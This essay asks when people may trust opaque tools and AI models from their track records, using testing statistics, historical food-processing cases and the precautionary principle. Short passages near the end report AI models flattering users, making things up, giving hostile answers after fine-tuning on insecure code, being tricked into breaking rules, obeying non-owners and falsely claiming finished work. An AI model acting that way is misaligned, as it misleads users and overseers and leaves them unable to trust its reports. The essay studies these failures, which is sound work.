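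Durán uses a notorious case to show why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no criminal convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, it could tell which was which roughly 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. But laws and courts decide who counts as a criminal, and no accepted science connects their decisions to facial features such as the curve of the mouth. Durán concludes that the researchers had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because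 of their face, however well the network sorted the photographs.

This raises the theory's main difficulty, which is that nobody has settled what counts as evidence of reliability. It is the first of three challenges in Alvarado's (2024) *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, also treats it as the main issue. With the photographs, critics could dismiss a high score because they already knew something about crime. If an AI system does a job that no expert understands well, critics may have no such knowledge with which to question a high score.

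Durán admits that he can't say in general which indicators matter most or what to do when they conflict, but he replies that the same is true of instruments people already trust. Biologists rely on a microscope because its makers followed the laws of optics, trained users know what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report. None of this is conclusive, and an indicator that seems good today may lose its value. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore says that reliability gives people only "defeasible" reasons to use a system's outputs, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn.

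Doboszewski and Elder offer a more practical reply by saying what the evidence should be in one field. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. They would let astronomers use an opaque program if its developers had trained it on a wide range of physically possible cases, tracked the biases their choices might introduce, and tested it on objects astronomers had already studied by other means. For any other object, they would trust a result only if independent methods agreed with it.

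Doboszewski and Elder describe a neural network that learned to estimate how much matter the universe contains from a single simulated galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But after training on galaxies from one simulation, it failed on galaxies from another. They also warn that agreement between methods can be misleading. PRIMO, a program that produced a sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87, builds on results from the earlier images, so its agreement with them is hard to treat as independent support.

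I think their conditions answer the objection reasonably well for black holes, because astronomers can compare results with other methods. The conditions help less when an AI system is the only way to do the job.

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of these philosophers use, raised a different objection. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates it with a face-recognition program that nearly always picks out the right suspect. Humphreys held that one egregious mistake could give people grounds to stop calling the program reliable, even though it would hardly change the success rate. Durán considers this a serious challenge, but answers that such errors happen when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people can look for these flaws beforehand. He may be right, but someone still has to weigh how often a tool fails against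 how much harm each failure does.

### The rule of three

In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (2017), Matt Scherer opposed a ban on opaque AI systems, arguing that people had used vaccines and drugs for centuries without understanding them. He said testing made this acceptable because it "very likely" exposes any hidden dangers before a drug goes on sale, and he wanted thorough testing for AI as well. Whether testing does expose a hidden danger depends on how rare the danger is and how many tests there are.

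Suppose a tool has the same probability $p$ of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a perfect record would be. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, take "surprising" to mean a chance of less than 5 per cent and solve

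$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool has no failures in $n$ trials, the upper 95 per cent bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures, and the tests give no good reason to rule this out.

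The bound is not an estimate. The tool may fail far less often than that, or never. The trouble is that 3,000 successful trials can't distinguish well between tools that differ a great deal:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
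| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |

If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people taking it will probably miss the harm. Scherer's confidence in testing is therefore justified for common dangers but not for rare ones. This is partly why drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Testers would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in 10 million.

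### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft designers work to a much stricter standard. For a failure that would destroy a passenger plane, the usual target is no more than one per billion flight hours. The same reasoning works for hours as for trials. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at one per billion hours,

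$$T \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours} \approx 340{,}000\ \text{years}$$

A company that ran a thousand copies of the system at once would still need about 340 years without a failure in any of them.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods can't measure reliability at the level needed for software on which lives depend. They showed that it would also take an impossible amount of testing to extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, which some engineers had hoped to do.

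Engineers also hoped to improve reliability by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions together. If two programs each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testers could confirm the first figure in about ten years with one machine, or much sooner with several. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and experiments found that separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. To show that two particular programs were independent enough, engineers would need about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. The same problem affects Nanda's proposal that AI developers combine several imperfect safety methods. The combination may well be better than any one method, but developers can't calculate its failure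 rate by multiplying the individual rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a different starting point. They asked how confident someone should be who begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance that the program will run for a further $t$ hours without failing is

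$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a thousand good hours, then, the chance of a thousand more is only one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in a thousand. Anyone more confident than that needs another reason, such as knowledge of how the program works or experience with similar programs.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered these other reasons, including good engineering practice and the analysis of a system's parts. They found that combining them with testing lets people demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly enough. They concluded that no method existed for showing that a system dependent on complex software had reached the highest levels of reliability. They did not claim that such software must be unsafe. A program may fail less than once in a billion hours, and people may have no way of knowing it.

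This limits London's argument. Trials can replace a theory when the question is whether a drug helps one patient in five or a program misses one tumour in fifty, but not when even one failure in a million uses would be too many. In such cases, people who don't know the mechanism have little to rely on except their tests, though knowing it doesn't guarantee a solution.

### When the arithmetic holds

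All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, the conditions and the tool stay the same, and somebody notices each failure. If one of these assumptions is false, the real failure rate can be well above the bound.

Testers can easily overestimate how independent their tests are. If they ask a chatbot 3,000 versions of the same question, they learn a lot about that question, but the rule of three does not give them a bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate for questions in general. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can run millions of tests without putting a patient at risk, but they have to make the tests different enough to count as independent.

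In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software, which had worked properly on the Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's flight path. The Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity, and the software converted that number to a format too small to hold it. As Durán points out in his reply to Humphreys, the engineers had reused the software without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because none of them would have produced a number that large.

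A record of success is also weaker evidence when the tool itself changes. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule now as it did in 1899, so its record keeps growing. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and strictly speaking, each new version starts with no record. People can reasonably carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but how much depends on what the training changed, and the developers often can't say.

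Finally, a failure nobody notices goes into the record as a success. Being able to test an AI millions of times helps least here, because someone or something has to judge the answers, and a wrong answer can look right. Medicine has had the same problem with far fewer cases. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for some eighty years before studies published around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. Many of those children were already seriously ill, so a doctor who saw one get worse had little reason to suspect the aspirin. Vane had explained about ten years earlier how the drug relieves pain, but his explanation had not led anyone to expect the disease.

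## Check whether the next use resembles the past ones

Aspirin had a long record in adults with headaches, but doctors could infer little from that record about children with influenza. Relying on a record under different conditions is extrapolation. Everyone extrapolates, since no two uses are exactly alike, but it is hard to know which differences matter.

Suppose a carpenter's glue never fails in dry rooms but fails half the time in damp ones. The overall failure rate is an average over the kinds of job,

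$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of jobs of kind $c$ and $r_c$ is how often the glue fails in them. If one job in 1,000 is in a damp room, the carpenter sees one failure in 2,000 jobs and thinks the glue is excellent. A boatbuilder, half of whose joints get wet, then buys the same glue on the carpenter's advice, and a quarter of his joints fail. Another ten years of dry rooms would have made the record longer without warning him.

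A chemist who knew that water dissolves the glue could have warned him before he built anything, and could also have told him that the colour of the wood makes no difference. Knowing the mechanism adds to a record of past uses by letting people work out which changes in conditions are dangerous and which they can ignore. People who don't know it can copy the old practice exactly, including the steps that look pointless, but they may not realise what the practice includes.

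### Maize without the lime

People in Mexico and Central America grew maize for thousands of years, and they usually cooked it with lime (the mineral) or wood ash before grinding it. This process, nixtamalization, loosens the skins and makes a dough that holds together, so cooks had good reasons for it unrelated to vitamins. But maize holds most of its niacin, or vitamin B3, in a form the gut can't absorb, and the alkali releases some of it. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* puts the amount at 8 to 65 per cent. People who get too little niacin and too little tryptophan, an amino acid the body can turn into niacin, develop pellagra. It causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia, and can be fatal without treatment.

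Europeans adopted maize without the lime treatment. They had mills to grind it, and ground maize made a cheap, filling porridge. According to *Pellagra*, a German-language history of the disease in the Austrian Empire, Spanish farmers began growing maize widely in the second half of the sixteenth century, and it reached Italy around the middle of the seventeenth. In 1735 the physician Gaspar Casal noticed strange rashes on the necks, hands and feet of poor peasants around Oviedo, in northern Spain. Doctors first blamed the sun, because the rash appeared on bare skin. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* reports that others suspected the air, an infection or heredity.

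Many doctors came to suspect maize, but some thought only spoiled maize was harmful. In 1909 Italy still had twenty-two special pellagra hospitals, according to *Pellagra* (1909), a report in the British journal *The Hospital*. By then the disease was also well established in South Carolina. By the usual estimate, about three million Americans developed it between 1906 and 1940, and 100,000 died. *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium* dates Joseph Goldberger's work linking pellagra to a lack of B vitamins to 1926, and the isolation of niacin to more than a decade later, about two hundred years after Casal saw his first patients.

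Someone who knew the mechanism could have told Europeans who needed to treat maize with lime and who could safely skip it. Wealthy Italians ate untreated maize as polenta without getting pellagra because they also ate meat and eggs, which supply what it lacks. Leaving out the lime was disastrous for labourers who ate little else. The explanation also made treatment cheap. A doctor who worked in Tanzania in the late 1970s recalls in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* that he and his colleagues cured patients within days with an injection costing a few pennies. The same people typically came back a year later, at the end of the dry season, when their villages had only stored maize left.

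### Cassava and the missing steps

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that protects itself with cyanide. It stores a compound called linamarin apart from an enzyme that breaks it down, and when an animal bites the root, the two mix and release cyanide. Cooks can make the root safe with the same reaction by grating or soaking it, then letting the cyanide wash out or evaporate. Boiling a whole root, which seems like the obvious precaution, can destroy the enzyme and leave the linamarin in place. Gut bacteria may then release the cyanide after the meal.

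In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare highly toxic cassava. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests that they may grow it because it gives bigger harvests. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Henrich points out that boiling removes much of the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who wanted to save time might just boil the roots and see no harm. Her family could fall ill years later, and she would have little reason to blame the shortcut. Henrich concludes that people often do better to copy such a custom faithfully than to rely on their own understanding of it.

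Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago, and Henrich says the Portuguese brought it without the processing methods. Parts of the continent still suffer from konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs. It follows weeks of eating poorly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 cases in published reports up to 2009, including 3,459 in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 2,404 in Mozambique. They also cite an unofficial estimate of at least 100,000 cases in 2000. The gap is wide partly because konzo strikes poor and remote places. During a drought in Mozambique in 1981, doctors at first suspected a virus, and they had to search for two months to learn how far an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases had spread. Counts of paralysis also leave out milder harm. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava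 cyanide* describes poorer cognitive performance in children from affected areas who don't have konzo.

Henrich's explanation is probably incomplete. African farmers developed their own methods, many of which remove about as much cyanide as the Amazonian ones, which typically remove 97 to 99 per cent. Some poison remains in both cases. The body uses sulphur from protein to make it less harmful, and people in Amazonia eat a lot of fish. Mozambique's coast escaped the 1981 outbreak fairly lightly, probably for the same reason. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* also gives nutrition a prominent role. If this is right, fish helped make Amazonian cassava safe, even though it was not part of the recipe.

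Conditions can also change for people who stay in one place. In Kahemba, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, women are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often cut this short when trade is brisk or during drought. Drought also makes the plant itself more poisonous. Flour in northern Mozambican markets contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in an ordinary year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10. A family that followed its usual recipe could therefore eat far more poison than the year before.

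Farmers' ignorance is only partly to blame. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* argues that war, drought and poverty have taken away their choices, and a hungry family may eat the roots early even though they know the roots need another night. But people who don't know what a step is for are more likely to drop it. In one Nigerian survey, more than 90 per cent of cassava farmers did not think of the crop as toxic. The usual local method removes most of the cyanide, so this belief does little harm until somebody finds a quicker method.

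Even a partial explanation helps. Nzwalo and Cliff report that nobody has established which compound damages the nerves. But researchers know how cyanide leaves the root, and that was enough to devise a simple remedy. The cook wets the flour and lets it stand in a thin layer for a few hours, so that the enzyme can finish releasing the cyanide and the gas can escape. Rural communities in Mozambique and Tanzania accepted the method when researchers tried it there.

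### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for the habit of taking answers first and leaving explanations for later. He adapted it from "technical debt", programmers' term for the later work created by a hasty repair. Zittrain doesn't think all intellectual debt is bad. He writes that only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and he is happy for an AI to invent pizza toppings without a theory to explain them. The patient in his example is taking the drug for the same illness doctors tested it on, so she isn't extrapolating very far.

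His first worry is about unusual situations. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image-recognition program classified it, with complete confidence, as guacamole. They also painted a model turtle so that the program took it for a rifle from every angle. The program's excellent record on ordinary photographs didn't protect it, because an attacker can look for cases that the record doesn't contain, like the damp jobs in the glue example, and use only those.

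Zittrain also worries about what happens when separate systems meet. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than \$1.7 million. One seller was setting its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, apparently to be slightly cheaper. The other was charging 1.27059 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule was sensible on its own. Together they multiplied the price by

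$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268$$

in every round. At that rate a \$50 book passes \$1.7 million in about 44 rounds. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own rule against ordinary competitors.

There are soon too many such combinations to test. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations if patients may take any number of them together. Zittrain notes that doctors discover many harmful interactions only after the drugs are on sale. He expects the same problem on a larger scale with machine learning, because one system's output increasingly becomes another's input.

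He proposes a public register of the places where people rely on answers they can't explain. Companies whose data and algorithms the public relies on might also have to deposit copies with universities or in escrow, so that researchers could look for the missing theory where the stakes are highest. The register would help when conditions change, because somebody would know what to check again. It would help less when nobody knows that they rely on something unexplained. Spanish farmers, for example, could hardly have registered the missing lime, because they didn't know lime had any effect on health.

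### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of computer model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another model, trained on the same data, learned rules that people could read, and one surprising rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

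Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and several colleagues described the case in their 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low.

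Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger. Researchers usually test such a model on patient records they kept out of its training. Those patients had been to the same hospitals, so the ones with asthma had also received intensive care, and the model's predictions for them would have been correct. The predictions would have failed only when doctors acted on them.

The researchers could have corrected the asthma rule by hand, but they were more concerned that the neural network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model. In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues reported that a new model, which doctors could inspect, was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. It gives each factor, such as age or blood pressure, its own score, adds scores for some pairs of factors, and displays every score as a graph. It learned the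 asthma pattern again, and its graphs also showed a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because doctors treat them quickly too.

London, who defends opaque programs in medicine, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this case. The model was correct about who will die under normal care, since asthma patients who receive intensive care are at lower risk. A hospital could use the predictions to find other groups who need more attention. The data could not show who would die *without* that care, because that is a question about causes. He therefore wants to confine each program to the task it was tested on. He adds that a readable model can also mislead people, since they may mistake a pattern for a cause. A careless reader of the asthma rule might decide, for example, that asthma protects the lungs.

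I think London is right about where the fault lay, but the example supports the case for understanding more strongly than he allows. Someone had to notice that the model was predicting something different from what the hospital needed to know, and they noticed because they could read a rule. London also wants trials in real clinics before a hospital adopts a model. A large enough trial would probably have exposed the problem, but only after some asthma patients had gone home with pneumonia.

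### How much of an AI model's record carries over

With large language models, the tool and the conditions of its use often change together. A company replaces the model, connects it to new software and runs more copies of it, sometimes all in the same month. People who trusted the old arrangement then have to decide how much to trust the new one.

There is a reasonable case for carrying over much of the trust earned by the old model to the new one. A new model usually comes from the same company, which used similar data and methods, and broad skills such as translation rarely disappear. Developers can also run all their old tests on the new model before they release it. Medicine has a precedent, since manufacturers change the strains in influenza vaccines most years and regulators don't ask for a large new trial every time.

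But regulators can be relaxed about influenza vaccines because they know what has changed and roughly what the change will do, which developers of language models often don't. In April 2025 OpenAI published test results for o3, a successor to its o1 model. On a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59 per cent correctly, against 47 per cent for o1, but it also made things up about twice as often, 33 per cent against 16. A user who had checked o1 carefully would have been wrong to expect its successor to be more truthful.

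Smaller changes can cause trouble too. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard tests had looked good and a small trial with users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery.

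A 2025 experiment suggests why such changes are hard to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect vanished when the examples included a request for insecure code for a security class. Few people would have guessed that the code's stated purpose mattered more than the code itself. The experiment shows that a narrow change in training can have wide effects, but not that routine updates do, because the researchers deliberately chose bad data.

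Statisticians have a way to count an old record at a discount. Suppose the old model had $m$ uses without a failure, the new one has had $n$, and each old use counts as a fraction $a$ of a new one. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the new model's failure rate of about

$$\frac{3}{n + a\,m}$$

With a million good uses of the old model and 3,000 of the new one, the bound is about one failure in 334,000 uses if the old record counts in full, one in 34,000 if it counts at a tenth of its value, and one in 1,000 if it doesn't count at all. The bound depends mostly on $a$, which the formula doesn't determine.

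A tool's record of failure seems to carry over to its successor more reliably than its record of success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and the more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. It is therefore sensible to assume that a successor has its predecessor's known weaknesses until someone has tested for them, but not that it has all the same strengths.

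Giving a model new software tools changes what its mistakes can do, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that misunderstands "clear out my old messages" writes a useless paragraph, while an agent with access to the mailbox may delete it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners or revealed private information, and some reported finishing jobs when the computer's files showed they hadn't. These are case studies, so they give no failure rate. But most of these failures could not have appeared in a record of polite conversation, because a chatbot has no access to an owner's files.

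The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The size of the gap depends on the job. Doboszewski and Elder's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar objects can apply even within a single black hole. They would let an opaque program monitor it at the sharpness of earlier images, but wouldn't rely on the program for details finer than the telescope can resolve. A company could likewise trust a new model to go on summarising reports after a few checks, but treat its first week with the payments system as a new use.

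A thousand exact copies of a model, each doing the old job alone, should fail at the old rate. But they will tend to fail on the same inputs, so a problem that would have caused one bad decision can cause a thousand on the same morning. Different models often fail together too, as separately written programs do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

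Copies that work together are in another new situation, because each one's output changes the conditions the others work in. Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. Testing a single copy more thoroughly would not have exposed this, just as neither bookseller could have discovered the \$1.7 million book by studying its own pricing rule. The developers would have to test the group at roughly the size it will have in use, with the same tools, and test it again when either changes.

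## Work out how bad failure could be

Whether to use a tool again depends partly on how bad a failure would be, even when its past record applies perfectly to the next use. Suppose a water company uses two programs that nobody can explain. One plans the routes of its repair vans, and the other sets how much chlorine goes into the water. Each has run 3,000 times without a failure, and each run saves the company £10. If the route program fails, a crew goes to the wrong site and the company loses £1,000. If the chlorine program fails, people fall ill and the company loses £1 million.

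On average, a run is worth the risk if its benefit $B$ is larger than the failure rate $p$ multiplied by the cost of a failure $C$. That means

$$p < \frac{B}{C}$$

So the route program is worth using if it fails less than once in 100 runs, but the chlorine program must fail less than once in 100,000 runs to be worth using. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 runs. That is well within the limit for the route program but 100 times too high for the chlorine program.

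The upper bound is not the probability that the program will fail. It is the failure rate at which a record this good would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck, so it is deliberately pessimistic. For a best guess, the company could start as Littlewood and Strigini did, by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After $n$ clean runs, the plausibility of a rate $p$ is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, and the average rate is

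$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With 3,000 clean runs, that comes to one failure in 3,002. The choice between the two figures makes no difference to the decision:

| | Route program | Chlorine program |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of one run | £10 | £10 |
| Cost of one failure | £1,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Average loss per run at the upper bound | £1 | £1,000 |
| Average loss per run at the best guess | 33p | £333 |

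The company knows equally little about both programs, but its record supports using only the first.

The best guess depends heavily on the failure rate assumed before the first run. Here that rate is one half, which few engineers would believe of any program they were about to install. Someone with good evidence from similar programs can start lower. But if the company has only the record, it would need about 100,000 clean runs to justify the chlorine program using the best guess, and about 300,000 using the upper bound.

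Making failure cheaper would probably be easier. If a mechanical stop on the pump kept any wrong dose small enough to cost at most £1,000, the 3,000 runs would be enough, even though nobody would understand the program any better.

The table also treats the harm from a failure as known. Three thousand runs without a failure can't show how bad one would be. The engineers have to work that out from what the program controls and who drinks the water, which they can do without knowing how the program works inside.

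### Ruin

Averages make sense for the water company because it can pay for a bad day out of the savings from good ones. They can be badly misleading when one loss wipes out everything. Suppose a gambler with £1,000 stakes all her money on every round of a game that doubles it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise takes it all. Each round raises her average wealth by a fifth, to about £38,000 after 20 rounds. But only about one player in 27,000 still has any money by then. The average is high only because that player has about £1 billion.

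Ruin is a loss after which there is no further chance to recover or correct the mistake. Even a small chance of it adds up if people keep taking it. If each use of a tool carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 uses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 per cent. After 5,000 uses it is more than 99 per cent. Someone who can recover from failures would expect about one per 1,000 uses and could budget for it. For someone who can't, the 63 per cent is what matters.

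In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out that people easily miss how repeated risks of ruin add up. A tiny risk of ruin looks reasonable as a one-off, but it then seems just as reasonable the next time, and anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

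This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes the risk never shrinks. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all future years stays below 0.2 per cent. People can't learn from the ruin itself, but they can sometimes reduce a risk this way by learning from near misses or finding out how the tool works.

### The precautionary principle

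Taleb and colleagues use the mathematics of ruin to defend a version of the precautionary principle. If an action might severely harm the public and scientists lack near-certainty that it is safe, its proponents bear the burden of proof. This is alarm as defined at the start. Taleb and colleagues reserve the principle for harm that is both systemic and irreversible, with human extinction as the extreme case. For everything else, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They mention a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but they wouldn't call that case decisive, because smoking can't ruin everybody at once.

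They tell the two kinds of harm apart by asking whether damage in one place would spread to others. One person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, so a single fortune can dominate total wealth. Harm behaves like weight when accidents happen separately, as heart attacks do. When the parts of a system depend on one another, harm can behave like wealth, and the largest event may do more damage than all the others combined. Their example is the financial crash of 2008, before which banks had become closely connected and calm figures since the 1980s had persuaded people that the system was stable.

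Taleb and colleagues think that studying how a system is connected can often show analysts whether harm would spread, even when they don't know what would cause it. That would be a great help to anyone judging a tool whose mechanism is unknown. But people can still disagree about the connections. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops and judge the dangers of nuclear energy to be comparatively limited, while many people would consider nuclear energy the more dangerous of the two.

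In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation of an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. The best-known objection, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that this form "leads in no direction at all". For example, a regulator might have to decide whether to allow a new insecticide against mosquitoes that carry malaria. The chemical might harm people, so the principle tells her to forbid it. But if she forbids it, more people may die of malaria, so the principle tells her not to do that either.

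Sunstein criticizes a broader principle than the one Taleb and colleagues defend. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The weak version resembles the Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The strong version reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues also reverse the burden of proof, but only for a strictly limited kind of damage. The insecticide probably wouldn't trigger their principle unless it could cause harm that spread across the world.

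They don't fully escape the objection, though. They argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible benefit. But refusing a technology could also lead to ruin by some unlikely route. For example, a world without it might fail to stop a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so choosing between them still requires comparing the two probabilities.

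In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner responded to the objection that precaution leads to paralysis by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A person who always followed this rule would never cross the road to buy lunch. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would use it only when people can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, when they care little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and when the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that only realistic outcomes should count. Crossing the road doesn't meet the first condition, because people know roughly how dangerous it is.

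Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replied in a 2015 book that a precaution must be judged by the same standard as the danger it is meant to prevent. If some amount of evidence of serious harm is enough to ban a chemical, then equally good evidence that the ban would cause serious harm is enough to reject the ban. When both options fail, people should require stronger evidence, or evidence of worse harm, until at least one option passes. If several pass, he would choose the least costly. The regulator would then compare the evidence that the insecticide is harmful with the much better evidence that malaria is, and she would probably allow the insecticide.

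Gardiner and Steel show that precaution can give usable advice, but their answers depend on judging which dangers are realistic and how much evidence there is for each. This is hardest to judge for a catastrophe that has never happened. Physicists had to make such a judgment in the 1940s.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, American physicists were discussing how to build an atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe recalled in a Scientific American interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the question caused great excitement. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and rearrange, which releases energy. The physicists feared that the bomb would heat the nearby air enough to start this reaction, and that the energy released would heat the air around it,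 until the whole atmosphere had burned. They also worried about hydrogen in water vapour and in the sea.

They couldn't rely on a record of past success, because no earlier explosion had made air nearly as hot as an atomic bomb would, and testing a bomb could cause the very disaster they feared.

Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the physicist Arthur Compton to discuss whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men agreed experiments were needed to confirm that it would not. Hans Bethe estimated that the danger was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

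The fullest account of the reasoning is a classified report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the following year. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. So the three calculated a "safety factor" for air at every temperature $T$:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{energy lost per second}}{\text{energy produced per second}}$$

If $S$ is always greater than 1, any burning region cools down and goes out.

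They didn't know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision with enough energy caused a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as possible and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. The calculation also included energy loss. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

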